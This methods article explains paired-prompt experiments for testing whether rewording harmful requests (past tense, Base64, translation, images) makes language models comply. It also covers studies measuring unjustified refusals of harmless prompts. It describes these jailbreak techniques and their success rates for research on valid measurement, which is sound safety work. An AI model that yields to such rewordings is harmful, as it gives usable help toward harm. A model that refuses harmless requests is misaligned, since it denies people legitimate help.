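# Paired-prompt experiments on why language models stop refusing harmful requests

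## What is a paired-prompt experiment, and what problem does it solve?

A paired-prompt experiment tests whether the wording or presentation of a harmful request changes how a language model answers it. The experimenter takes a request that the model should decline, called the seed request, writes it in two forms that differ in one respect, gives both to the same model and compares the answers. This difference, such as English versus Chinese, is called the surface factor. Each version of the full set of prompts is called an arm, so an experiment on language might have an English arm and a Chinese arm. For example, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote direct requests for harmful help as questions about how people had done such things in the past. Models that had refused the direct form often answered the past-tense form.

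### Refusals, judges and success rates

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large and mixed collection. Developers then train it further on example answers and on feedback about which answers are better. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Developers cannot write out every phrasing of every harmful request, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that safety training has to generalize from a few examples per kind of harm.

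A refusal is an answer that declines the request, and unsafe compliance is an answer that gives usable help with it. Some answers are neither. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sorted answers by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. In one test, they sent requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, in Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked for replies in the same code. The model refused 6 percent of the requests and gave on-topic answers to 3 percent. The other 91 percent were unclear, mainly because the model could not read the encoding. Counting every non-refusal as unsafe compliance would give a rate of 94 percent. Even the 3 percent may include answers that gave no usable help, because the study did not grade answers for quality or accuracy.

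The judge that assigns these labels can be a person, a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge scores an answer as unsafe. It depends as much on the scoring rule and the number of attempts as on the model. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) used a scorer that grades each answer from 0 to 1, then counted an attack as successful if any run scored above 0, so a faintly helpful answer counted as much as a complete one. The number of attempts matters even more. If a model gives an unsafe answer 5 percent of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in twenty tries of the same prompt is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

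Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for similar reasons. They liken these to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. No sample size would make that comparison valid, because the two numbers measure different things. They add that most studies of attacks equate safety with refusal, an assumption that is increasingly challenged.

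### Why two unrelated sets of prompts mislead

The choice of requests can cause the same mistake. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses less often in Chinese than in English, and has an existing collection of 100 harmful requests in each language, compiled by different people. Suppose also that the model refuses 90 percent of requests about weapons and 40 percent of requests for misleading advertising in either language. These numbers are invented.

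| | English set | Chinese set |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 80 | 30 |
| Advertising requests | 20 | 70 |
| Refusals of weapons requests (90%) | 72 | 27 |
| Refusals of advertising requests (40%) | 8 | 28 |
| All refusals | 80 | 55 |

The model refuses 80 requests in English and 55 in Chinese, but this gap of 25 percentage points arises only because the English set contains more requests of the kind the model readily refuses. A different mix can also hide a real effect. Chinese might lower the refusal rate from 90 to 70 percent for weapons requests and from 40 to 20 percent for the others. If the English set has 40 weapons requests and the Chinese set has 80, the model refuses 60 requests in each set, and the researcher wrongly reports that language makes no difference.

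A little algebra separates the two ingredients. Write $w_k$ for the share of requests of kind $k$ in a set and $r_k$ for the rate at which the model refuses that kind, with E and C for the two languages. The gap in overall refusal rates is then

$$R^E - R^C = \sum_k w_k^E\,(r_k^E - r_k^C) \;+\; \sum_k (w_k^E - w_k^C)\,r_k^C .$$

The first sum is the effect of language, and the second comes from the difference in mix. In the table, the first sum is zero and the second is $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.25$. Collecting ten thousand requests per language, with each language's mix unchanged, would only measure that irrelevant 0.25 more precisely.

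Pairing removes the second sum. The researcher asks every request in one seed set in both languages, so the shares $w_k$ are identical in the two arms. If the seed set has the same mix as the English collection, the model refuses 80 requests in each language. With the Chinese collection's mix, it refuses 55 in each. Either way, the researcher correctly finds no gap.

Sorting the requests by topic and adjusting the totals afterwards would correct only for the categories someone thought to sort by. Requests also differ in how specific they are, how severe the harm would be, and the deliverable, meaning what a fully cooperative answer would provide. Pairing balances all of these differences without anyone having to list them. The result still depends on the choice of seeds, because the weights $w_k^E$ remain in the first sum. If Chinese affects advertising requests more than weapons requests,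 the size of the measured effect will depend on how many of each the experimenter included.

### Where the method comes from

Linguists have long reasoned this way with minimal pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in a single sound and have different meanings. "Let" and "lit", for example, show that English treats their two vowels as distinct. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to language models with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each set isolating one grammatical contrast ("The cats annoy Tim" against "The cats annoys Tim"). It tested whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The pairs were controlled for length and vocabulary, because both affect a sentence's probability regardless of its grammar. The templates occasionally produced nonsense, such as somebody running around some glaciers, but both sentences in a pair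 were equally implausible, so implausibility could not explain a difference between them. For the same reason, an odd or unusually mild seed request does not undermine the comparison between paired prompts.

In a minimal pair of this sort, one sentence is right and the other wrong. In a paired-prompt experiment on refusals, the two answers should match, so the design more closely resembles the invariance test, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software testing in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the correct output alone and counts how often the output changes anyway. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not affect whether a program rates the tweet as positive or negative, yet Google's commercial service for rating sentiment failed 20.8 percent of such tests. The tester doesn't need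 to know the correct rating of any tweet, only that it is the same before and after the change. For harmful requests, the tester has to show that the two prompts ask for the same thing, which takes a good deal of work.

Contrast sets reverse the test by using small edits that do change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to write such edits for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A model that keeps its old answer after the edit has missed something. In safety research, the equivalent would be to edit a harmful request until it is harmless and see whether the model stops refusing. Gardner and colleagues also warn that such tests can expose a failure but cannot certify that there is none, because nobody can try every input near the original. This limit applies to the whole family of methods. For example, a model that refuses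 both versions of 100 requests may still answer the Chinese version of the next one.

Social scientists came to the same design through studies of discrimination. Survey data on wages and hiring have the same problem as the two collections of prompts above, because employers see more about applicants than researchers do, and two workers who look alike in a survey may look different to an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by sending nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a distinctively White or African American name. Applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés for each callback, and applicants with African American names about 15.

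Language models allow a more tightly controlled version of this experiment. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and rely on chance to even out the differences between them across the study. An experimenter can give the same model both versions of a request in separate conversations, so that neither version appears in the other's conversation.

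The audit literature also supplies the main caution, which is that the signal an experimenter changes may convey more than intended. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, note that a name suggestive of race may also suggest social class, age, nationality or religion. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that, strictly, they had measured the effect of how names sound. They also checked the names against mothers' education in birth records and found little relation between that education and callbacks. Pashley and colleagues recommend a factorial design, which varies several signals, such as race and income, in every combination so that the analyst can estimate the effect of each. Similarly, a prompt translated into Chinese may be vaguer, shorter or more formal than the English one.

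### The hypothesis that made the method attractive

Safety researchers became interested in paired prompts because of an idea about why safety training fails. Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly conflicts with its training to refuse. An attacker exploits this by writing a prompt for which refusing would go against the model's training more than complying would. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs because developers pretrain a model on a larger and more diverse body of text than they use for safety training, so the model has abilities that safety training never covered. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model interprets and answers it because its training to refuse does not carry over.

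Base64 was their clearest example. A large model probably learns to read it from web text during pretraining, but safety training probably contains few harmful requests written in it. On 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3 percent in plain text and to 34 percent when Wei and colleagues encoded the request and asked for an encoded reply. For Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, the figure rose from 0 to 38 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read Base64, gave almost no harmful answers. This fits the hypothesis well, because a model must have a capability before its safety training can lag behind it. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

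When only the input was encoded, however, GPT-4 answered just three of 32 requests (9 percent), compared with one in plain text, and Claude v1.3 answered none. Most of the effect appeared only when the reply was encoded too. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the opening words of an answer help determine whether the model goes on to refuse, which is a somewhat different mechanism from unfamiliar input.

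Those models are long out of date, but the hypothesis is still used. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from it, describing safety training as prone to overfitting the patterns in a limited set of data. The paper tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time succeed in combination.

Mismatched generalization is a claim about kinds of input, so it can be tested by keeping the request the same, changing the kind of input, and checking whether the refusals disappear. Many of the attacks circulating in 2023 could not test it this way because they added instructions or role play, which changed what the prompt asked for. Broomfield and colleagues therefore used only pairs of prompts with the same meaning. They link each prompt in one set to exactly one prompt in another, and count a system as safe across the link only if a safe answer to either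 prompt guarantees a safe answer to the other. This restriction excludes some cases that Wei and colleagues had classed as mismatched generalization, such as asking for an article in the style of a disreputable website, because they have no plain-English counterpart with the same content.

### From a difference to its cause

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a paired experiment with 100 seed requests finds 10 unsafe answers in the English arm and 30 in the Chinese arm. The weakest claim is that the answers differ between the arms, which is certainly true of these 200 answers and the labels this judge gave them. Chouldechova and colleagues would call this a descriptive claim. They separate it from the inferential claim that the same gap would appear across a wider population of requests. Whether the inferential claim is justified depends on how the experimenter chose the seeds and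 how much the answers vary by chance.

Saying that the change of language made the answers differ is a stronger claim. Pairing rules out explanations based on the seed request itself, but not those based on anything else that changed with the translation. The translator may have softened a verb, or turned a demand for instructions into a request for an explanation. The judge may label Chinese answers less accurately than English ones. Each of these is a confound, a second difference between the arms that could account for the 20 additional unsafe answers, and an experimenter has to rule them out one by one.

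An even stronger claim is that the model answered in Chinese because its safety training contained too little Chinese. The experiment did not test this, because it did not vary the training. Wei and colleagues hedged a similar claim, writing that safety training "likely" lacked encoded inputs and conceding that with proprietary models they had only indirect confirmation of their hypotheses. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the pretraining side of the supposed mismatch between pretraining and safety training. Broomfield and colleagues chose Welsh and Tamil as test languages because they make up 0.012 and 0.047 percent of a large web crawl widely used for pretraining, compared with 43.42 percent for English. But the hypothesis depends on how those figures compare with the contents of safety training, which cannot be learned from the crawl.

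Another explanation could also produce the 10 and 30. The model might have seen plenty of refusals in Chinese but still be worse at recognizing harmful requests in that language. The two explanations call for different fixes. If the training data lacked refusals in Chinese, adding some should close the gap. If the model has trouble recognizing harm in Chinese, adding refusals may make it refuse more Chinese requests in general, including harmless ones.

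## When do two prompts make the same request?

In the invented experiment with 10 unsafe answers in English and 30 in Chinese, the 20 additional answers are evidence about the effect of language only if each Chinese prompt makes the same request as its English partner. Researchers call this condition semantic equivalence. For harmful requests, the two prompts must match in what the user wants and how harmful a full answer would be, as well as in the general sense of the words.

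### A formal definition and its gaps

Broomfield and colleagues define the condition formally. They write $M$ for their one-to-one link between two sets of prompts, so that each prompt $x$ has a partner $y = M(x)$. A pair is semantically equivalent if it meets two conditions:

- The prompts convey the same core meaning. The experimenter can show this either by measuring how similar their embeddings are or by specifying a reasonable transformation that turns one into the other, such as translation.
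- The prompts are equally harmful, written $I(x) = I(y)$, where $I$ sorts every prompt into one of two classes, safe or unsafe.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, so researchers usually measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts.

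Let $S(x)$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. A system is safe across the link, or "M-link safe", when $S(x) = S(M(x))$ for every pair of prompts $x$ and $M(x)$. This standard only requires consistency, so a model that answers every harmful prompt in full meets it, because both answers in each pair are unsafe. An experimenter therefore also needs the rate of unsafe answers in each arm.

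Classifying requests only as safe or unsafe is too coarse for most experiments. A request for a rough overview of a fraud and a request for a complete plan may both count as unsafe. If the two prompts also differ in language or tense, an experimenter could pair them, find that the model answers the overview more often, and attribute the result to the language or tense.

Embedding similarity can miss the same problem. A request for instructions and a request to explain the same procedure share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings can be close even though good answers to them would be quite different. A few words may change the purpose of a long prompt. The definition sets no similarity threshold, and Broomfield and colleagues acknowledge that no universal standard of semantic distance exists.

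Two prompts can also each pass a similarity threshold when compared with a third prompt, but fail it when compared with each other. Suppose prompts A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C. An angle with a cosine of 0.9 is about 26 degrees, so A and C can be 52 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.62. A series of small rewrites can therefore each pass the threshold and still end in a different request, which couldn't happen if every rewrite kept the same meaning.

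The definition accepts a specified transformation in place of measured similarity, so a pair can meet the condition on core meaning without anyone having compared the two prompts. But specifying a transformation doesn't guarantee that the result keeps the original meaning. For example, "Translate into Welsh" is a clear instruction, but the translation may still be bad.

### Would one answer serve for both?

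A more practical test, which is our own and not taken from any of the studies, is whether a full answer to one prompt would also be a full answer to the other. The experimenter has to check both directions, because a detailed answer often satisfies a vague request but a vague answer does not satisfy a detailed one.

To compare two harmful prompts, the experimenter can note what kind of help each one asks for, on what subject, in how much detail and for what setting. Nobody should write full answers to harmful requests just to compare them. The experimenter can also apply the same rewrite to some harmless requests, which models will answer in full. If those answers become vaguer or shorter after the rewrite, the rewritten harmful prompts probably ask for less too.

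Some evidence suggests that the kind of help requested itself affects how safely models respond. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. The models were most often safe on all three versions when the task called for a plan or a procedure, and much less often when it called for an explanation or troubleshooting. Rewriting a request for steps as a request for an explanation could therefore produce more unsafe answers even if the surface feature being tested, such as tense, had no effect.

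An encoding such as Base64 comes closest to passing the deliverable test. Decoding the prompt recovers the exact original text, so one answer serves for both versions, unless the prompt also asks for an encoded reply, which changes the form of the deliverable. But the model has to decode the text before it can respond, and it may fail. Models may also fail to understand text placed in an image. Broomfield and colleagues found that models properly understood only 2.83 percent of Welsh and Tamil instructions presented as images, compared with 44.82 percent of those presented as text. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes low attack success rates for non-English text in images to models' failure to recognize the harmful content, not to stronger refusal. Prompts like these are equivalent for a competent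 reader but not for the model under test, so the experimenter has to check comprehension separately.

Translation is always approximate. Even when every word has a good counterpart, the language may change what a helpful answer contains. If a user asks in Polish for a letter to the tax office, a full answer would probably address the Polish authorities and follow Polish law. An English translation of that letter would not help someone in Ohio. Requests that depend on local law, institutions or products are therefore poor seed prompts for experiments on language, unless they name the country.

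Changing a prompt's tense changes the time it refers to. "How do I make soap?" calls for usable instructions, with quantities. "How did people make soap in the past?" can be answered completely by describing wood ash and animal fat, without quantities. Detailed modern instructions might just about answer the historical question, but the historical account would not be enough for someone trying to make soap, so the two prompts do not make the same request. Adding a recent date and asking for the same level of detail would make the requests more similar, but it would also change more words.

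Whether a new framing changes the request depends on the framing. Asking for a story in which a baker explains how to make sourdough is different from asking for the recipe, because a good story might leave the recipe out. Adding a reason ("I teach a baking class") changes the stated purpose but not the deliverable, so the deliverable test is not enough. Uppaal and colleagues built their benign, ambiguous and malicious versions on the premise that the right amount of help depends on the user's purpose even when the task is the same. A model that gives more help to someone with a plausible legitimate reason may be behaving as intended, and an experimenter who counts the difference as a failure has assumed that purpose should not matter.

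### Writing the pairs

Human translators can preserve details that software loses, but they may also tone down a request they find repellent. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, forbade translators to remove or sanitize harmful intent and told them to flag any phrase they could not translate. It also asked for cultural equivalence instead of word-for-word translation, which makes the prompts sound more natural but lets more than the language change. An overly literal or garbled translation, on the other hand, can hide a real weakness in the model. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu became more common when human translators replaced machine translation.

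Templates give the experimenter the most control. A template is a fixed sentence with a gap for the subject of the request, so every pair in the experiment differs in exactly the same words. A reader can check the template once instead of checking hundreds of rewrites. But any flaw in the template recurs in every pair. If the template turns requests for instructions into questions about history, adding more seeds will not average out the flaw. Templates also exclude seeds that do not fit the sentence, so the remaining requests tend to be short and fairly uniform.

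Machine back-translation produces paraphrases by translating a prompt into another language and back. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate with languages very unlike English, such as Japanese, Finnish and Arabic, so that the wording would change. They tried the languages in a fixed order and kept the first result whose similarity to the original, measured on the letters, was between 0.30 and 0.88. This range excludes near-copies and very different texts, but a paraphrase that drops a crucial "not" can still fall well within it. The main advantage of translation software is that it does not refuse harmful text. However, the experimenter cannot choose what changes, so back-translation suits ordinary paraphrasing but not putting a request into the past tense.

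Restructuring a request usually requires a person or a language model. Most language models have had safety training, so they may refuse to rewrite a harmful request or quietly make it milder. Zhou and colleagues used a model for only one of their four kinds of rewrite, the indirect or hypothetical question, and gave the model instructions that discouraged refusal. A separate model judged that 82.4 percent of these rewrites preserved the original intent, compared with more than 90 percent for each of the other kinds.

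Al Sahili, Patras and Purver met the same difficulty on a larger scale in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), where they used models to translate seven English prompt collections into 11 languages. In a trial on 70 Thai translations per configuration, some models returned refusals, broken formatting or incomplete conversations. In the full run, 978 of the 6,820 translations planned for two of the collections initially failed the automatic checks. Repeated attempts with another model reduced the failures to four.

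Discarding the 978 would have been easier, but it could have biased the set. A translator will refuse the most alarming requests first, so the remaining prompts will be milder than the original seeds. If the experimenter also removes the English partner of each refused prompt, the comparison between arms stays fair but applies only to the milder requests. Softening a prompt is worse than refusing to translate it, because the softened prompt stays in the experiment, and when the model answers it more often, the difference looks like an effect of language.

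Whatever the method, the experimenter should finalize the text before testing and send exactly the same text to every model. Some experiments ask the model under test to translate or rephrase the harmful request and then answer its own version. Zhou and colleagues object that this confounds the ability to rewrite with safety. A model that translates badly will appear safe because it is answering a garbled request, while a better translator faces the real one. Each model also answers a different prompt, so their results aren't comparable. Finalizing the text in advance also prevents experimenters from revising a rewrite until some model answers it. Unsafe answers to a rewrite selected this way would not show how such rewrites usually perform.

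### Checking the pairs

The most direct check is to have someone who knows both languages read both prompts. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a human annotator proofread a random sample of 100 machine-translated prompts, with an average agreement of about 97 percent. If 97 of 100 translations in a language are sound, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole set runs from about 92 to 99 percent. Up to about 8 percent could therefore be faulty, which is a serious problem if the effect under study is only a few percentage points. A bilingual reader can also approve a fluent translation without noticing that it asks for less detail, especially if the subject is technical. It would help to have two raters independently answer whether both prompts request the same deliverable.

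Bilingual raters are expensive and, for some languages, hard to find, so many researchers use automatic checks instead. Al Sahili and colleagues applied several of these checks to the same translations.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi, a translation-quality score | Source and translation, by predicted quality | Mean of 0.84 |
| Embedding similarity | Source and translation | 0.84 to 0.92, depending on the collection |
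| Translation back into English | Source and returned English, by embedding similarity | 0.92 to 0.95, depending on the collection |
| Judge reads one prompt at a time | Whether each prompt is harmful or benign | Labels match for 92.6% |
| Judge reads both prompts together | Whether the intent or mathematical content is the same | Preserved in 99.6% |

CometKiwi belongs to the COMET family of models, which learn to predict how human raters would score a translation. It needs no human reference translation, so it is convenient for new prompts. But a score for overall quality gives no special weight to the one word that makes a request harmful or sets the level of detail. The scores are also not comparable across languages, as Al Sahili and colleagues warn. Bengali had the highest mean score and Arabic the lowest, yet the judge that read prompts one at a time relabeled 8.5 percent of harmful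 prompts as benign after translation into Bengali and 8.1 percent after translation into Arabic.

Embedding similarity also fails to detect prompts that were never translated, which are identical to their source and so get the maximum similarity of 1. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the prompt was still in English in 274 of the translations they audited, or 1.2 percent. In an experiment on language, such a pair puts the same prompt in both arms, which pulls the measured effect towards zero. A simple program that identifies the language of a text catches most of these cases.

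Experimenters who can't read the target language can check a translated prompt by translating it back into English. Any change in meaning may come from the back-translation rather than the original translation. A poor translation can also go unnoticed, because a word-for-word rendering that puzzles a native speaker can come back as flawless English, particularly when the same system translates in both directions. Al Sahili and colleagues used an unrelated system for the back-translation, which makes shared mistakes less likely. They think the resulting scores probably underestimate translation quality, because the second system adds its own errors.

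Translation can also change how harmful a text appears to a judge. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a model labelled answers to harmful requests in their original language and in translation. The two labels agreed for 72.4 percent of the 163 answers to Igbo requests and 83.1 percent of the answers to Swahili requests. For Igbo, the share labelled harmful rose from 46.6 to 57.1 percent after translation. The study compared labels for answers, not prompts, but a judge who reads prompts only in translation faces the same uncertainty.

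Having a judge decide whether the intent is preserved comes closest to testing whether two prompts make the same request. The two versions of this check in the table gave very different results, even though both used Gemma 3 12B as the judge. When it read each prompt alone, it changed its label from harmful to benign after translation for 6.7 percent of harmful prompts. When it read source and translation side by side, it found softening in only 0.3 percent of the safety and conversation items. Al Sahili and colleagues note that models tend to be lenient in side-by-side judgments. Judging each prompt alone avoids that leniency, but the judge's other errors can then affect the result.

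Those errors are common. On the English prompts, the judge agreed with the benchmarks' own labels only 88.7 percent of the time. If it mislabeled the source and the translation independently, each 11.3 percent of the time, even perfect translations would receive matching labels only about 80 percent of the time ($0.887^2 + 0.113^2$). The observed rate was 92.6 percent, which suggests that the judge often makes the same mistake on both versions. Matching labels therefore show that the judge was consistent, but not that it was right or that the translation kept the meaning.

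The judge that labels each prompt separately also directly implements Broomfield and colleagues' condition $I(x) = I(y)$, and it shares the weakness of having only two classes. If one prompt asks for instructions and the other for an explanation, the pair can still pass because both requests are harmful. Asking the judge what each prompt wants the model to produce, without showing it the other prompt, would catch more of these changes. People would still be needed. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that bilingual human review remains necessary, and they did not yet have verified human results for their own collection.

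### From pairs to clusters of paraphrases

If equivalence between two prompts is hard to establish, equivalence across a larger group is harder still, but a group can show whether a model's behaviour depends on one unlucky wording. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and colleagues (2025), in *When Safety Blocks Sense*, built ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts, for this purpose. Its prompts are meant to be harmless, so it measures unjustified refusals and not unsafe compliance. They drew 2,000 seeds from three public benchmarks and generated five variants of each by replacing words, changing the level of formality, softening or hardening keywords, and rewriting more freely. Each variant had to pass three automatic filters:

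- a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 between sentence embeddings, to preserve the intent;
- an overlap in characters of at most 0.90, to exclude trivial edits;
- a combined score between 0.30 and 0.70 from three classifiers of toxicity, hate speech and general safety, to exclude harmful prompts.

The filters are loose. Two variants that each have a similarity of 0.60 with the seed could in principle have a similarity as low as $2 \times 0.60^2 - 1 = -0.28$ with each other. Real paraphrases of one sentence would rarely be so far apart, but the filter does not rule it out. A middling classifier score is also weak evidence that a prompt is harmless, and replacing a keyword with a harsher one might justify a refusal.

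The usual measure for such a collection is the false rejection rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Anonto and colleagues add a confusion index, which is meant to show how arbitrary the refusals are. For each refused prompt $r$, they find the five accepted prompts $a$ with the most similar embeddings and compute a score for each:

$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,D(a,r) + 0.1\,P(a,r) + 0.5\,L(a,r).$$

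Here $D$ is the average difference between the embeddings of the words or word fragments, $P$ is the average difference in the probabilities that the model gives them, and $L$ is the difference in how unexpected each whole prompt is to the model, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The index for a refused prompt is the average over its five neighbours. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

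These measures can distinguish models that have nearly the same refusal rate. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, refused 499 of the 10,724 prompts, and Qwen 3 8B, from 2025, refused 500. Yet the confusion rate was 40.88 percent for Mistral and 0.40 percent for Qwen. For o3, an OpenAI model also released in 2025, it was 29.7 percent. Anonto and colleagues infer that a model can refuse more often without becoming less consistent.

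The hundredfold gap between Mistral and Qwen is largely due to the choice of threshold. Mistral's average index was 0.737 (standard deviation 0.038), and Qwen's was 0.670 (standard deviation 0.034). A threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average but more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, so a modest difference in averages produces a much larger difference in rates. At a threshold of 0.60, which Anonto and colleagues used for two separate moderation filters, every refused prompt counted as confused.

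It is also unclear whether a high index means a contradiction. The five neighbours come from all the accepted prompts, not only those in the same cluster. A cluster has at most six members, so if a model refuses two of them, each must have at least one neighbour that began as a different request. The score also rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike inside the model, which could happen because they ask for different things. In the analysis of Mistral, the confusion rate was highest, at 64.3 percent, for prompts that kept the seed's words but had drifted from its meaning. That figure is unreliable because it rests on only about 14 refusals, but a measure of inconsistency between equivalent prompts would ideally not be highest for prompts whose meaning has drifted.

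Uppaal and colleagues use a simpler measure. For each of their 115 tasks, they took the ambiguous version, which has both a legitimate and a harmful use, and added four paraphrases. They counted how often a model's answers to the five wordings were all safe, all unsafe or mixed. Averaged over the 20 models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, 53.24 percent of the sets of five answers were all safe, 21.39 percent were all unsafe and 25.37 percent were mixed. An overall unsafe rate would be the same for a model that fails on all five wordings of a fifth of the tasks and a model that fails on one wording of every task.

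GPT-5.4 wrote all these prompts, and another language model checked the three main versions before human review. Four annotators then confirmed that the benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task shared a topic. None of the seven questions they answered was about whether the four paraphrases kept the meaning of the original. The 25 percent figure depends on that equivalence, which is supported mainly by the instructions given to the model that wrote the paraphrases. Small changes are especially likely to matter in ambiguous requests, because a slightly more suspicious verb can make the harmful use seem more likely than the legitimate one.

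The grading adds further uncertainty. Uppaal and colleagues compared their automatic grader with four humans on a scale of harm from 0 to 3. For answers to ambiguous prompts, the grader differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points, while a single human differed from the average of the other three by 0.56. Errors of this size can move an answer across the line between safe and unsafe and turn a uniform set into a mixed one. Chance can also produce mixed sets, since most of the models ran at default settings that allow answers to vary from run to run. A model that gave an unsafe answer 5 percent of the time regardless of wording would produce mixed results in $1 - 0.95^5 - 0.05^5$, or about 23 percent, of sets of five. Running the original wording five times for each task would show how often mixed sets occur without paraphrasing.

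## How is an effect calculated from pairs of answers?

Each seed request in a paired experiment has two potential answers, one to the original prompt and one to the rewrite. Let $Y_i(0)$ be 1 if the answer to the original form of seed $i$ is unsafe and 0 if it is not, and let $Y_i(1)$ be the same for the rewrite. The rewrite's effect on that seed is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which is 1 if the answer became unsafe, −1 if it became safe and 0 if nothing changed. The average effect over $n$ seeds is

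$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\bigr].$$

Because the same model can answer both forms in separate conversations, the experimenter observes both outcomes for every seed.

The pairs fall into four groups:

| | Rewrite: unsafe | Rewrite: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: unsafe** | $a$ | $c$ |
| **Original: safe** | $b$ | $d$ |

"Safe" here covers every answer that is not unsafe compliance, including useless ones. The unsafe rate is $(a+c)/n$ for the original prompts and $(a+b)/n$ for the rewrites. Subtracting one from the other removes $a$:

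$$\hat\tau = \frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Only the discordant pairs, in which one arm's answer is safe and the other's is unsafe, affect the difference. For example, Zhou and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 370 harmful requests in English and in Chinese translation. Between English and Chinese, 24 answers changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe. The other two counts follow from the published unsafe-answer rates of 7.6 percent in English and 13.5 percent in Chinese.

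| | Chinese: unsafe | Chinese: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English: unsafe** | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| **English: safe** | 24 | 318 | 342 |
| **Total** | 50 | 320 | 370 |

The average effect is $(24-2)/370$, or 5.9 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is $\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$, or 1.3 points. That gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.3 to 8.6 points. If the two sets of 370 requests were unrelated but had the same unsafe rates, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and reducing it to 1.3 points would take more than 1,000 requests per language.

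### The exact McNemar test

If the translation made no difference, a discordant pair would be as likely to be unsafe in English as in Chinese. The 26 discordant pairs would then behave like 26 tosses of a fair coin, and a split of 24 to 2 would be very unusual. The exact McNemar test calculates how unusual. It adds up the probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one and doubles the sum to allow for either direction:

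$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}} = 2 \times \frac{1 + 26 + 325}{67{,}108{,}864} \approx 0.00001.$$

If $b$ and $c$ are equal, $p$ is 1. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* notes that the exact test never produces false alarms more often than its stated threshold, but favours the less cautious mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's $p$. In this example the mid-p value is about 0.000006, so the choice of test makes no practical difference. It can matter when there are few discordant pairs.

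The $p$-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. Among 37,000 seeds, a split of 24 to 2 would give the same $p$-value but an effect of only 0.06 points. The totals in each arm don't determine the $p$-value either. The invented experiment had 10 unsafe answers in English and 30 in Chinese. If all 10 seeds that fail in English also fail in Chinese, the discordant pairs split 20 to 0 and $p$ is about 0.000002. If no seed fails in both languages, the split is 30 to 10 and $p$ is about 0.002. Experimenters should therefore publish the discordant counts as well as the two rates.

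Zhou and colleagues ran 20 of these tests, one for each pairing of four rewrites with five models. If no rewrite had any effect and the tests were independent, 20 tests at the 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 64 percent of the time. To limit this risk, they used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest $p$-value by 20, the next smallest by 19 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. The result for Chinese and GPT-4o-mini remains significant, with a corrected $p$-value of at most 0.0002.

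### One request in five forms

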